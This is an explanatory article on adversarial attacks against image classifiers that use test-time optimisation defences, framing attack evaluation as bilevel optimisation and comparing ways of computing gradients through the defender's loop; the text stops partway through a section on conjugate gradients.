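# Bilevel optimisation and truncated backpropagation in attacks on defences that optimise

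## Adversarial attacks and defences that run an optimisation

Bilevel optimisation deals with problems in which one optimisation contains another. Attacking a machine-learning defence is such a problem when the defence itself runs an optimisation, for example when it cleans each incoming image by a few dozen gradient steps before passing it to a classifier. To test such a defence, an attacker searches for an input that still fools the classifier after the cleaning, so the value of each candidate input depends on the result of the defender's optimisation. Backpropagation computes derivatives by working backwards through a chain of computations. Truncated backpropagation reduces the computation needed for the attacker's gradient by going back through only the last few steps of the defender's loop.

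### Adversarial examples and the limits on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each correctly classified image they tried, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and they always found a barely visible one. Random noise did much less damage, which shows that the direction of the change matters and that finding a harmful direction takes a search. On handwritten digits, the network still classified about half the images correctly when noise had made them hardly readable, but far fainter adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

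In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a reason why small changes to an input can fool a network. Suppose a linear unit computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, and the weights have average size *m*. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, each in the direction of the sign of its weight, changes the sum by ε*mn*. This change grows with *n* while ε stays fixed, and even a small image has thousands of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient.

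Before anyone can test a defence, they must define what counts as a "slight" change to the input. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every defence to come with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For images, what the attacker can do is usually defined by a perturbation limit, ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε, on the distance between the original image *x* and the altered image *x′*. The most common measure of this distance is the maximum norm, ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single value in the image.

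The figure 8/255 recurs throughout this literature. Ordinary digital images store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. A limit of ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm, about 0.031, lets the attacker change every colour value at once, each by at most eight steps up or down. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are exact and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

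Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture, its weights and exactly how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle is that a designer must not rely on the method staying secret. If the defence draws fresh random numbers for each input, the attacker need not know those numbers but does know their distribution.

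### How the standard attacks search

Most white-box attacks start from projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the fast gradient sign step many times with a smaller step size, and after each step it pulls the image back inside the limit. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the update, here for the maximum norm:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

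*L* is a loss that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label *y*, α is the step size, and *B* is the set of images within ε of the original. The projection clips any value that is more than ε from its original value. Despite the "descent" in its name, PGD increases the loss when used as an attack, whereas ordinary training decreases it. It usually starts at a random point in *B*.

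The result depends heavily on the step size α, and a poor choice makes a model look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built APGD, which adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with a large step of 2ε and adds momentum, so that each move keeps part of the previous one. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving it returns to the best point it has found. The user chooses only the number of iterations. On 43 models, average accuracy under attack was 54.00 per cent for APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss and 54.84 per cent for the best general setting of PGD, so the better search alone lowered accuracy by less than a point.

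Croce and Hein built AutoAttack by combining two versions of APGD, each with its own loss, with two existing attacks: FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, with a gap of more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. AutoAttack has since become a common way to measure robustness, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it.

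If a defence adds fresh noise to every input, the gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. Attackers can handle this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several independent draws of the randomness. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) devised EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* for physical objects, where the camera's position and the light vary at random. They 3D-printed a toy turtle with an altered surface pattern, and an image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each APGD step against randomised defences, so the attack takes considerably more computation.

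### Why a failed attack proves little

Testing a model with a single attack can greatly overstate its robustness. One of the 49 models classified 81.30 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell only to 79.67 per cent under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, but to 40.22 per cent under the full AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein traced the failure to the scale of the network's raw class scores. These were so large that the probability of the correct class rounded to one and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounded to zero for almost every pixel, which left PGD with almost no gradient to use. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD effective again without changing any of the classifier's decisions, so the network had been just as fragile all along. The second loss in AutoAttack avoids the problem because it divides one difference between class scores by another, which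 cancels the scale.

An attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one may have used a bad step size, an unsuitable loss or too few iterations. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and nobody can try them all. Mathematical proofs can rule out the remaining attacks for some networks, but usually only for those designed with the proof in mind.

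The accepted remedy is the adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence under test, but it is not a complete one. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one with well-known techniques, even though almost all had already faced adaptive attacks by their own inventors. They concluded that this work cannot be automated, because each defence needs a loss and a search method that fit it. This conclusion is in tension with the appeal of AutoAttack, which needs no such fitting. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than a final one, which seems the right way to read any AutoAttack figure.

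### Static defences, defences that optimise, and two places to attack

Most of the defences discussed so far are static, meaning that the weights stay fixed after training and the input passes through the network once, unaltered. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these with defences that optimise at test time, altering either the input or the model itself. The paper calls such defences "adaptive", a term unrelated to adaptive attacks. They are appealing because they can respond to each particular input, whereas a static network has to withstand every permitted change with one set of weights. However, they slow classification, sometimes by a factor of hundreds, and are much harder to evaluate. AutoAttack was not designed for them, and RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, excludes them.

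The examples above are all evasion attacks, which alter the input at test time and leave the trained model unchanged. Poisoning attacks alter the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Both are standard categories in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy lists privacy attacks as a third category for predictive models. Poisoning matters here because training is an optimisation, so the attacker faces a defender's optimisation loop even when the finished model is static.

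### The bilevel problem

Against a static network the evader has one optimisation to solve: choose the change to the image that maximises the loss. Once the defender optimises as well, the problem has two levels. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (2023), which names adversarial machine learning among the applications, describes the general situation as one in which solving the upper problem requires solving the lower one. In symbols:

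$$\max_{u \in U} \; F\big(u, v^*(u)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad v^*(u) \in \arg\min_{v} \; G(u, v)$$

The attacker chooses the outer variable *u* from the permitted set *U* to make *F* large. The defender chooses the inner variable *v* to make *G* small. For a defence that cleans images, *u* is the perturbation, *v* is the cleaned image, and *F* is the classifier's loss on that cleaned image. For poisoning, *u* is the change to the training data, *v* is the trained weights, and *F* might be the model's error on test images.

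This is harder than ordinary PGD because the defender's solution *v*\* depends on *u*. When the attacker changes *u*, *v*\* moves too, and *F* responds to both. An attacker who treats *v*\* as a constant computes a gradient that ignores the defender's response. Against the image-cleaning defence, that gradient would be zero, since the perturbation reaches the classifier only through the cleaned image. In practice the defender also stops after a fixed number of steps, often well short of the true minimum, so the attacker has to account for the loop's actual output instead of the exact solution.

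Adversarial training often causes confusion here because it also contains a loop, but that loop runs only during training. For each batch of training images, the defender runs an attack such as PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. Papers write this as a minimisation over weights with a maximisation over perturbations inside it, which closely resembles the formula above. After training, the network is fixed, and an evasion attack on it is an ordinary single-level problem that PGD can tackle directly. Only an attacker who alters the training data has to account for the loop, because those changes pass through every weight update, and through the simulated attacks inside the training, before they have any effect.

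Croce and Hein's results fit this account. They measured a robust accuracy of 44.04 per cent for a 2018 CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, compared with the 47.04 per cent reported in the original paper. This drop of three points is small, since some other defences lost more than thirty.

### Weak gradients through the loop

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how a defence that runs an optimisation loop at test time can make gradients vanish or explode. The defended model can be written as *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* is the defender's optimisation and *f* is the classifier. Unrolled, *g* is an extremely deep network, since each iteration takes the output of the last one as its input. The derivative through it is a product with one factor per iteration, and long products tend either to shrink towards zero or to blow up. If every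 iteration halved the influence of the original pixels, twenty iterations would reduce it to about a millionth.

A tiny gradient can be accurate. If a cleaning loop draws all nearby images towards the same result, its output really is insensitive to very small changes. But a somewhat larger change, still within the limit, may make the loop settle on a different result and the classifier give a different label. The gradient at the starting point carries no information about this, so PGD, which relies only on local gradients, can wander or stall. An evaluator who sees only the final figure cannot distinguish this failure of the attack from real robustness.

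Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences presented at one 2018 conference as robust to white-box attacks, and found that seven depended on unusable gradients. The causes included loops, steps without a derivative, and randomness. With attacks that repaired or replaced the gradient, they broke six of the seven completely and one in part. In 2022, Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine defences that optimise at test time, and these too were all less robust than their papers had reported.

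## Writing the attack as a bilevel problem

Before attacking a defence that optimises, an evaluator has to write down its inner problem. For most such defences, this means specifying the variable that the loop changes, the objective, the starting point, the number of steps, any random draws, and every place where the attacker's input enters. The published description may omit some of these details. Closed-loop control, a 2021 defence by Chen, Li and Zhang, corrects a network's internal activations as an image passes through it. Croce and colleagues found that some settings in its code differed from the paper and that others appeared in neither, so they had to search for a configuration that roughly reproduced the reported behaviour before they could attack it.

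### What test-time defences are made of

Croce and colleagues call a defence input purification if its loop changes the input, and model adaptation if the loop changes the classifier's weights, stored statistics or activations. Of the nine defences they tested, seven purify inputs and two adapt the model.

They also list four building blocks of these defences. All nine defences use an iterative algorithm, and those that run gradient descent take between one and forty steps. Seven rely on an auxiliary network, such as a generative model or a discriminator that estimates whether someone has tampered with the input, and a white-box attacker has that network's weights too. Three involve randomness, either directly, by adding noise, or indirectly, by sampling other images. Only one, a purifier by Mao and colleagues, uses external data, comparing each input with a collection of other images.

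In the released code, the other images used for comparison came from the same batch that the attacker had altered. This version appeared to add about four points of robust accuracy against attacks computed on the undefended classifier and then transferred to the defended one. When Croce and colleagues rewrote the defence so that the comparison images were separate and hidden from the attacker, the gain over the undefended classifier disappeared.

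### Three defences written out

The table below gives the six entries for three defences. Hedge Defense, a purifier that Wu, Pan and colleagues proposed in 2021, moves each image in the direction that raises the classification loss summed over all classes. The idea is that a wrongly classified image has steeper gradients, so a move large enough to change a wrong label can leave a correct one unchanged.

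*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) introduces DENT, short for defensive entropy minimisation. DENT adjusts a trained network during testing to make its predictions more confident. It does this by minimising their entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ over the class probabilities *p*ᵢ, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The optimisation loop changes only the scale and shift parameters of the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. DENT can also smooth the input, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tests the strongest version, DENT+, without smoothing.

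The third column describes a whole training run. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) is a standard method for adapting a classifier to unlabelled data from a new source. Chen and colleagues turned it into a defence by training a new network for every batch of test images.

| | Hedge Defense | DENT+ | DANN, retrained for each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Input purification | Model adaptation | Model adaptation by full training |
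| Building blocks | Iterative algorithm, randomness | Iterative algorithm | Iterative algorithm, auxiliary network, randomness |
| Inner variable | A second change to the image, up to 8/255 per value | Scale and shift parameters, separate for each image | All weights of the classifier and of a discriminator |
| Inner objective | Maximise the loss summed over all classes | Minimise the entropy of each prediction, but keep the batch spread over the classes | Classify the labelled training images; make training and test images look alike inside the network |
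| Starting point | Random point within the limit | The trained values, restored for each batch | New weights |
| Steps | 20 steps of PGD | 6 steps of an adaptive gradient method | 100 passes over the training data |
| Randomness | The starting point | None in the update itself | Initial weights, random cropping and flipping |
| Where the attacker's input enters | The image that the loop alters | The batch that the loop adapts to and then classifies | The unlabelled images used in training and then classified |

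Wang and colleagues describe DENT's update as deterministic, whereas Croce and colleagues list DENT among the randomised defences. Both descriptions can hold if the other images in the batch count as a random draw, since the result for one image depends on them. The step counts also differ. A hundred passes over 50,000 training images in batches of 64 take roughly 78,000 updates, while DENT+ takes six. An attacker can easily differentiate through six updates, but not through 78,000.

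The DANN column is close to poisoning, because the attacker's images become training data. However, the attacker wants errors on those same images rather than on unmodified test images. For ordinary poisoning, only the outer objective and the last row of the table would change.

The attacker needs to choose the outer objective as carefully as the inner one. An attack on closed-loop control only has to produce a wrong label, and the label can be wrong however large the defence's corrections are. Chen, Li and Zhang argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the attacker would have to steer those corrections towards zero. Croce and colleagues instead targeted the final label, using an approximate gradient. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, their attack reduced robust accuracy to 5.6 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent under an attack that ignored the defence.

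### The output of the algorithm, not the exact minimum

The textbook form of a bilevel problem uses *v*\*(*u*), an exact minimiser of the inner objective *G*. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, replace it with the value that a specified algorithm returns. Their applications are the tuning of training settings and meta-learning, but the convention suits attacks just as well. The defender's loop becomes a sequence of updates:

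$$v_0 = \Xi_0(u), \qquad v_{t+1} = \Xi_{t+1}(v_t, u), \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

and the attacker solves

$$\max_{u \in U} \; F\big(u, v_T(u)\big)$$

For gradient descent with step size γ, the update is Ξₜ₊₁(*v*ₜ, *u*) = *v*ₜ − γ∇ᵥ*G*(*v*ₜ, *u*). The starting point, the step size and the number of steps *T* are all part of the problem's definition. Shaban and colleagues define it this way because an exact minimiser is seldom available as a formula, and because the outer variable can then take account of the inner algorithm's imperfections, which an attacker can exploit.

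A one-number example shows what an attacker loses by assuming that the loop converges. Suppose a purifier starts at the attacker's value *u* and pulls it towards a clean value *c* by gradient descent on ½(*v* − *c*)², with a step size of 0.1. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so after *T* steps

$$v_T = c + 0.9^T (u - c)$$

The exact minimiser is *c* whatever the attacker does, so its derivative with respect to *u* is zero. After two steps, however, 81 per cent of the attacker's change remains, and after 20 steps about 12 per cent remains. This gives the attacker a usable gradient, which an attacker who assumes convergence would miss. Whether the remaining change is enough to change a label depends on the classifier.

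The assumption can also produce a gradient that points the wrong way. Implicit differentiation derives the gradient from conditions that hold only at an exact minimum. Shaban and colleagues note that when the inner loop only gets close to the minimum, the error in this gradient is uncontrolled, and a step along it may not improve the outer objective. An attacker trying to raise the classifier's loss may therefore lower it.

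The attacker can still search for a good input with a simplified loop, or any other approximation that works, as long as the final score comes from the defence as it actually runs. Against Hedge Defense, Croce and colleagues searched with only five inner steps, then measured accuracy on the full defence with twenty. On one robust network, accuracy was 61.1 per cent, lower than the 65.9 per cent on inputs computed without the defence and slightly lower than the 63.0 per cent of the same network undefended.

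### Who moves last and what the attacker knows

Some designers of test-time defences expect an advantage from moving after the attacker. In *A Research Agenda* (2019), Goodfellow argued that any fixed model, even one with random components, is a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found a weak point, and that models should therefore keep changing while in use. Wang and colleagues built DENT on a similar idea, which they call the last-move advantage. The attacker submits an altered image, and the defender then adapts the model to it. The attacker's gradient is always "stale" because it comes from the model before its latest adaptation. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, DENT+ raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5 to 82.3 per cent.

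Moving last helps the defender only if the attacker cannot predict the move. DENT starts each batch from known weights and applies a known, deterministic update, so an attacker with the code can run the update on any candidate batch before submitting it. The bilevel problem already accounts for this order, since the attacker chooses *u* first, knowing how *v*ₜ will respond at the final step *t* = *T*. Under the attacks that Chen and colleagues designed, DENT+ kept a lead of less than three points over the same networks without it, which is also evidence against a large last-move advantage.

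Random draws change the situation when the defender makes them after the attacker has committed to an input. Chen and colleagues call this private randomness. The attacker then has to maximise an average over the draws ξ:

$$\max_{u \in U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[F\big(u, v_T(u, \xi)\big)\big]$$

*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, illustrates the point with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers. If there are few copies and the attacker knows the exact noise, the defence is easy to fool. If the defence draws fresh noise, the same altered input has to work against noise the attacker has never seen.

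An evaluator can measure how much of a defence's robustness comes from randomness by fixing the random seed. Croce and colleagues did this for the purifier by Mao and colleagues. Robust accuracy was 58.4 per cent with fresh random draws and 56.4 per cent with a fixed seed, while the undefended classifier had 59.4 per cent. Randomness added about two points, but the purifier did not improve on the undefended classifier in either case.

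Chen and colleagues report a more encouraging result for the defender from adversarially retraining a network, with new random numbers, for each batch of test images. To simulate a well-informed attacker, they trained ten such networks, computed images that fooled the ten together, and tried these on another network trained with new random numbers. The lowest robust accuracy they measured on CIFAR-10 was 54.12 per cent, compared with 45.29 per cent for ordinary adversarial training. However, the attacker had the exact weights of the ordinary network but had to rely on transfer against the retrained one. A better transfer attack might close some of the gap, and few operators would find it practical to train a network for every batch.

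The attacker's problem also depends on whether the defence carries anything over from one batch to the next. DENT returns to its original weights after each batch, so the attacker can treat every batch as a separate problem. Runtime masking and cleansing, a 2020 defence by Wu, Yuan and Wu, instead continues from the model it produced for the previous input. If the updates use private randomness, an attacker cannot reconstruct the current model by repeating them, so the evaluator has to say whether the attacker can see that model. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker cannot, which makes their attacks harder and their low accuracy figures more convincing.

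For defences that work on batches, the threat model should also state whether the attacker controls one image or all of them, and who decides which images go together. Chen and colleagues let the attacker collect up to 256 altered images, sort them by label and submit them in that order. DENT+ then did worse than no test-time defence on each of the seven networks they tried. On the strongest network, robust accuracy was 50.3 per cent with DENT+ and 58.0 per cent without it. This is probably because part of DENT+'s objective spreads predictions over the classes, which is harmful when a batch contains only a few classes. Whether a real attacker could arrange such batches depends on the system. Wang and colleagues assumed a fixed test set.

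### Anti-Adversaries, where no bilevel attack is needed

Sometimes writing down the inner problem is most of the evaluation. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed a purifier that reverses the usual attack. An attacker changes an image to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label, so the defence changes it again to raise the confidence. The defender does not know the correct label and uses the classifier's own prediction instead:

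$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i f_i(x), \qquad \gamma_{k+1} = \gamma_k - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\gamma_k} L(f(x + \gamma_k), \hat{y})\big)$$

The inner variable γ is a change to the image, and *L* is the cross-entropy loss. The loop starts at γ₀ = 0 and takes two steps of size α = 0.15, with no randomness. The classifier *f* then labels *x* + γ₂. Alfarra and colleagues also write the defence as an exact minimisation with no limit on γ. That is quite different from the two-step loop, which can move each colour value by at most 0.30, though this is still nearly ten times the attacker's limit of 8/255.

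The loop starts γ from the attacker's image, which also determines the label ŷ that the loop reinforces. The defence fails because ŷ is the label *f* already assigns to the image, and the loop makes the classifier more confident in that label whether it is correct or the attacker has made it wrong. The decision therefore stays the same, apart from rare numerical errors that, according to Croce and colleagues, disappear with a smaller step size.

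Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged that any input that fools the original classifier also fools the defended one. They concluded that the original's robust accuracy is a lower bound for the defended version's, but their argument makes it an upper bound. Yet they reported that the defence raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53 to 79.21 per cent on their strongest CIFAR-10 network. At least 39 per cent of the test images have an adversarial version that fools the original classifier, and therefore the defended one, so the higher figure can only reflect a failure of the attack.

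The raised confidence causes the failure by flattening the cross-entropy loss, much as very large class scores do. Square Attack compares confidence scores, so the raised confidence weakens it too. Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per image, RayS reduced robust accuracy to 66.6 per cent both with and without the defence. Both versions of the classifier scored 63.7 per cent on adversarial images computed on the original classifier with APGD.

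Alfarra and colleagues could have replied that an attacker with full knowledge is the least realistic case, since they hold that view and put more weight on attackers who can only query the model. They prove, under smoothness assumptions, that one score-based attack needs more queries against a defended classifier. However, the proof assumes that the defender can move along the same direction the attacker is testing, and it addresses only how many queries that attack needs, not whether adversarial images exist. RayS also relies only on queries and uses less information than a score-based attack, yet the defence made no difference to it.

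## Computing the full gradient through the inner loop

To attack a defence with PGD, an evaluator needs the hypergradient, which is the derivative of the outer objective *F* with respect to the attacker's variable *u*, including the effect of *u* that passes through the defender's loop. The tutorial *Bilevel Optimization* (Hong, 2026) uses a small minimisation problem to show what happens when the loop's contribution is left out. The outer objective is ½(*u* − 3)² + ½(*v* − 1)², and the inner loop minimises ½(*v* − *u*)² over *v*, which gives *v* = *u*. The outer objective is then smallest at *u* = 2. Alternating between the two problems, with the other variable held fixed each time, leads to *u* = 3 because it ignores how *v* changes with *u*.

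### The chain rule and its two Jacobians

Suppose *u* has *N* components, the inner variable *v* has *M*, and the loop runs the updates *v*ₜ₊₁ = Ξₜ₊₁(*v*ₜ, *u*). A small change in *u* reaches *v*ₜ₊₁ directly, because *u* appears in the update, and indirectly, because it has already changed *v*ₜ. Shaban and colleagues give each route its own Jacobian, or matrix of derivatives:

$$A_{t+1} = \nabla_{v_t}\, \Xi_{t+1}(v_t, u), \qquad B_{t+1} = \nabla_u\, \Xi_{t+1}(v_t, u), \qquad B_0 = \nabla_u\, \Xi_0(u)$$

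*A* has *M* rows and *M* columns, and *B* has *N* rows and *M* columns. (Hong uses the same two letters the other way round.) For gradient descent on *G* with step size γ, they are

$$A_{t+1} = I - \gamma \nabla^2_{vv} G, \qquad B_{t+1} = -\gamma \nabla^2_{uv} G$$

so *G* must have second derivatives. If the defender's optimiser uses momentum, *v* has to include the momentum as well. The chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

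$$\frac{dF}{du} = \nabla_u F + \sum_{t=0}^{T} B_t\, A_{t+1} A_{t+2} \cdots A_T\, \nabla_v F$$

Each term of the sum measures the influence that enters at step *t* through *B*ₜ and passes through the remaining steps. The term in front of the sum accounts for any direct effect of *u* on *F*.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Bi-Level Optimization for Learning and Vision from a Unified Perspective*, distinguish loops in which the outer variable acts at every step from loops in which it only sets the starting point. Attacks include both kinds. The one-number purifier described earlier starts at *u* and closes a tenth of the remaining distance to a clean value at each step. There *B*₀ = 1, every later *B* is zero and every *A* is 0.9, so the chain rule gives the expected 0.9ᵀ. DENT+ starts from fixed trained values, so *B*₀ is zero, but the attacker's batch enters at each of its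 six updates and again when the adapted network classifies it. In ordinary poisoning the altered data also enter at every update, but the direct term is zero because the attacker measures *F* on unmodified test images.

### Reverse mode

Reverse mode works through the sum from right to left. The evaluator first runs the defender's loop and stores every state from *v*₀ to *v*_T. The backward pass starts with α_T = ∇ᵥ*F* and *h*_T = ∇ᵤ*F*, and for *t* = *T*, *T* − 1, …, 0 it computes

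$$h_{t-1} = h_t + B_t \alpha_t, \qquad \alpha_{t-1} = A_t \alpha_t$$

At *t* = 0 only the first of these is needed, and its result, *h*₋₁, is the hypergradient. The vector αₜ is the sensitivity of *F* to a small change in *v*ₜ, and *h* accumulates the attacker's influence from each step of the backward pass.

With two steps of the one-number purifier, the sensitivity starts at ∇ᵥ*F*, then falls to 0.9∇ᵥ*F* and 0.81∇ᵥ*F*. This last value is multiplied by *B*₀ = 1 and added to *h*. The attacker's gradient is therefore 81 per cent of the classifier's gradient, which matches the fraction of the attacker's change that remains after two steps.

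Liu and colleagues also derive the recursion from constrained optimisation. They treat each update as an equality constraint with its own Lagrange multiplier, and these multipliers are the vectors αₜ.

Computing the gradient does not require building *A* or *B* as a matrix. As *Efficient Curvature-Aware Hypergradient Approximation for Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes, standard automatic-differentiation software computes products of such matrices with vectors efficiently. PyTorch, however, treats a gradient computed inside the loop as a constant unless the programmer tells it to record how that gradient was computed. Without that record, every *A* becomes the identity matrix and every *B* after the first becomes zero. The program still runs, but the gradient it returns leaves out how the defender's steps respond to the attacker.

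A loop that takes sign steps, as PGD does, has the same effect even when the code is correct. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The Jacobian *B* therefore vanishes, but *A* is the identity, because each step adds something to the previous value. Hong concludes that both vanish, an error that is harmless when the starting point does not depend on *u*. When the loop starts at the attacker's image, however, reverse mode returns the gradient the attacker would get if the defender had added a constant to the image. An attack may still succeed with this gradient, but the evaluator should not describe it as a gradient through the defence.

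### Forward mode

Forward mode computes the same derivative while the loop runs. It carries along the matrix *Z*ₜ, the derivative of *v*ₜ with respect to *u*:

$$Z_0 = B_0, \qquad Z_{t+1} = Z_t A_{t+1} + B_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{dF}{du} = \nabla_u F + Z_T \nabla_v F$$

Forward-mode differentiation can discard each state as soon as it has computed the next, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps. However, the matrix *Z* has *N* × *M* entries, and updating it takes about *N* times as long as updating a vector.

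At four bytes per number, *Z* takes up about 38 megabytes for a purifier of CIFAR-10 images, where *N* and *M* are both 3,072, and about 155 gigabytes for one of 256 × 256 colour images. Forward mode is therefore a poor choice for an attacker who can change every pixel. It suits an attacker who controls only a few numbers, such as the angle and brightness of a photograph, or an evaluator who wants the derivative with respect to a single setting of the defence.

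### Checkpointing and the cost of memory

Reverse mode is fast but has to store every state. Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some states and recomputing the others. Suppose the loop has 100 steps and the evaluator stores every tenth state. They begin the backward pass by rerunning the loop from state 90 to state 100, storing those ten states, and backpropagating through them. They then discard these states, rerun from state 80 to state 90, and so on. At any time they hold about ten checkpoints and ten temporary states instead of 100. Every step runs forward twice, and the gradient is still exact. If the defence draws random numbers, the second run has to use the same draws as the first, or the recomputed states won't match the original ones.

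Shaban and colleagues compare the computing resources each method needs. In the table, *c* is the time for one inner step, and *K* is the number of steps that truncated backpropagation goes back through. The last column applies their formulas to a CIFAR-10 purifier with *T* = 100 and *K* = 10.

| Method | Extra time, in proportion to | Extra memory, in proportion to | Exact? | Numbers held in the example |
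|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mode | *cNT* | *MN* | Yes | 9.4 million |
| Reverse mode | *cT* | *MT* | Yes | 307,000 |
| Reverse mode, checkpoint every √*T* steps | *cT*, with the constant doubled | *M*√*T* | Yes | 31,000 |
| Reverse mode through the last *K* steps | *cK* | *MK* | No | 31,000 |

These formulas include only the memory for the states between steps. When each step runs a large neural network, the values inside the network take up far more memory. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) alter photographs so that image generators cannot learn to imitate the people in them. The alteration has to survive purification by a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from an image in many small steps. Their diffusion model for 256 × 256 images takes up 2 gigabytes,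 but tracking the gradient through only five denoising steps took up to 25 gigabytes.

One such image takes up less than a megabyte, so nearly all of that memory must go to the network's weights and internal values. An evaluator can save most of it by storing only the image after each step and rebuilding the internal values one step at a time, which makes checkpointed attacks on diffusion purifiers practical. Yang and colleagues also mention the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards to obtain the gradient with constant memory but does not save time. They gave up on the full gradient and attacked a simpler objective. Earlier researchers, whom they cite, did use the full gradient, with a faster sampling method to limit memory, but reported that the attack was ineffective, so computing the exact gradient does not guarantee a strong attack.

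Checkpointing saves even more memory when the defence trains a network. The retrained DANN defence makes roughly 78,000 updates. If its network had ten million weights, each state would take up 40 megabytes, and storing all the states would take about 3 terabytes. Checkpoints at every 279th update would take about 11 gigabytes. Each gradient would still take more compute than two full training runs, and PGD needs a new gradient at every outer step.

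### Implicit differentiation

Implicit differentiation avoids the path altogether by using a property of the point where the loop ends. At an exact, unconstrained minimum *v*\*(*u*), the gradient of the inner objective is zero, and it stays zero as *u* changes and the minimum moves:

$$\nabla_v G\big(u, v^*(u)\big) = 0 \quad \text{for all } u$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to *u* gives

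$$\nabla^2_{uv} G + \frac{dv^*}{du}\, \nabla^2_{vv} G = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dv^*}{du} = -\nabla^2_{uv} G\, \big(\nabla^2_{vv} G\big)^{-1}$$

and the chain rule turns this into the hypergradient:

$$\frac{dF}{du} = \nabla_u F - \nabla^2_{uv} G\, \big(\nabla^2_{vv} G\big)^{-1} \nabla_v F$$

The matrix ∇²ᵥᵥ*G* is the Hessian of the inner objective and describes how *G* curves in each direction. The derivation requires *G* to be twice differentiable and the Hessian to be invertible. It holds for any optimiser the defender uses and any number of steps, provided that the optimiser reaches the minimum.

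In Hong's example, the Hessian is 1 and the mixed second derivative is −1, so d*v*\*/d*u* = 1. The hypergradient is then (*u* − 3) + (*v* − 1), which equals 2*u* − 4 at the inner optimum. This is zero at the correct answer, *u* = 2.

#### Conjugate gradients

The inverse is the obstacle. For a network with ten million weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁴ entries, far too many to store. The evaluator only needs the inverse multiplied by one vector, however, and can find that product by solving a linear system:

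$$\nabla^2_{vv} G\; z = \nabla_v F, \qquad \frac{dF}{du} = \nabla_u F - \nabla^2_{uv} G\; z$$

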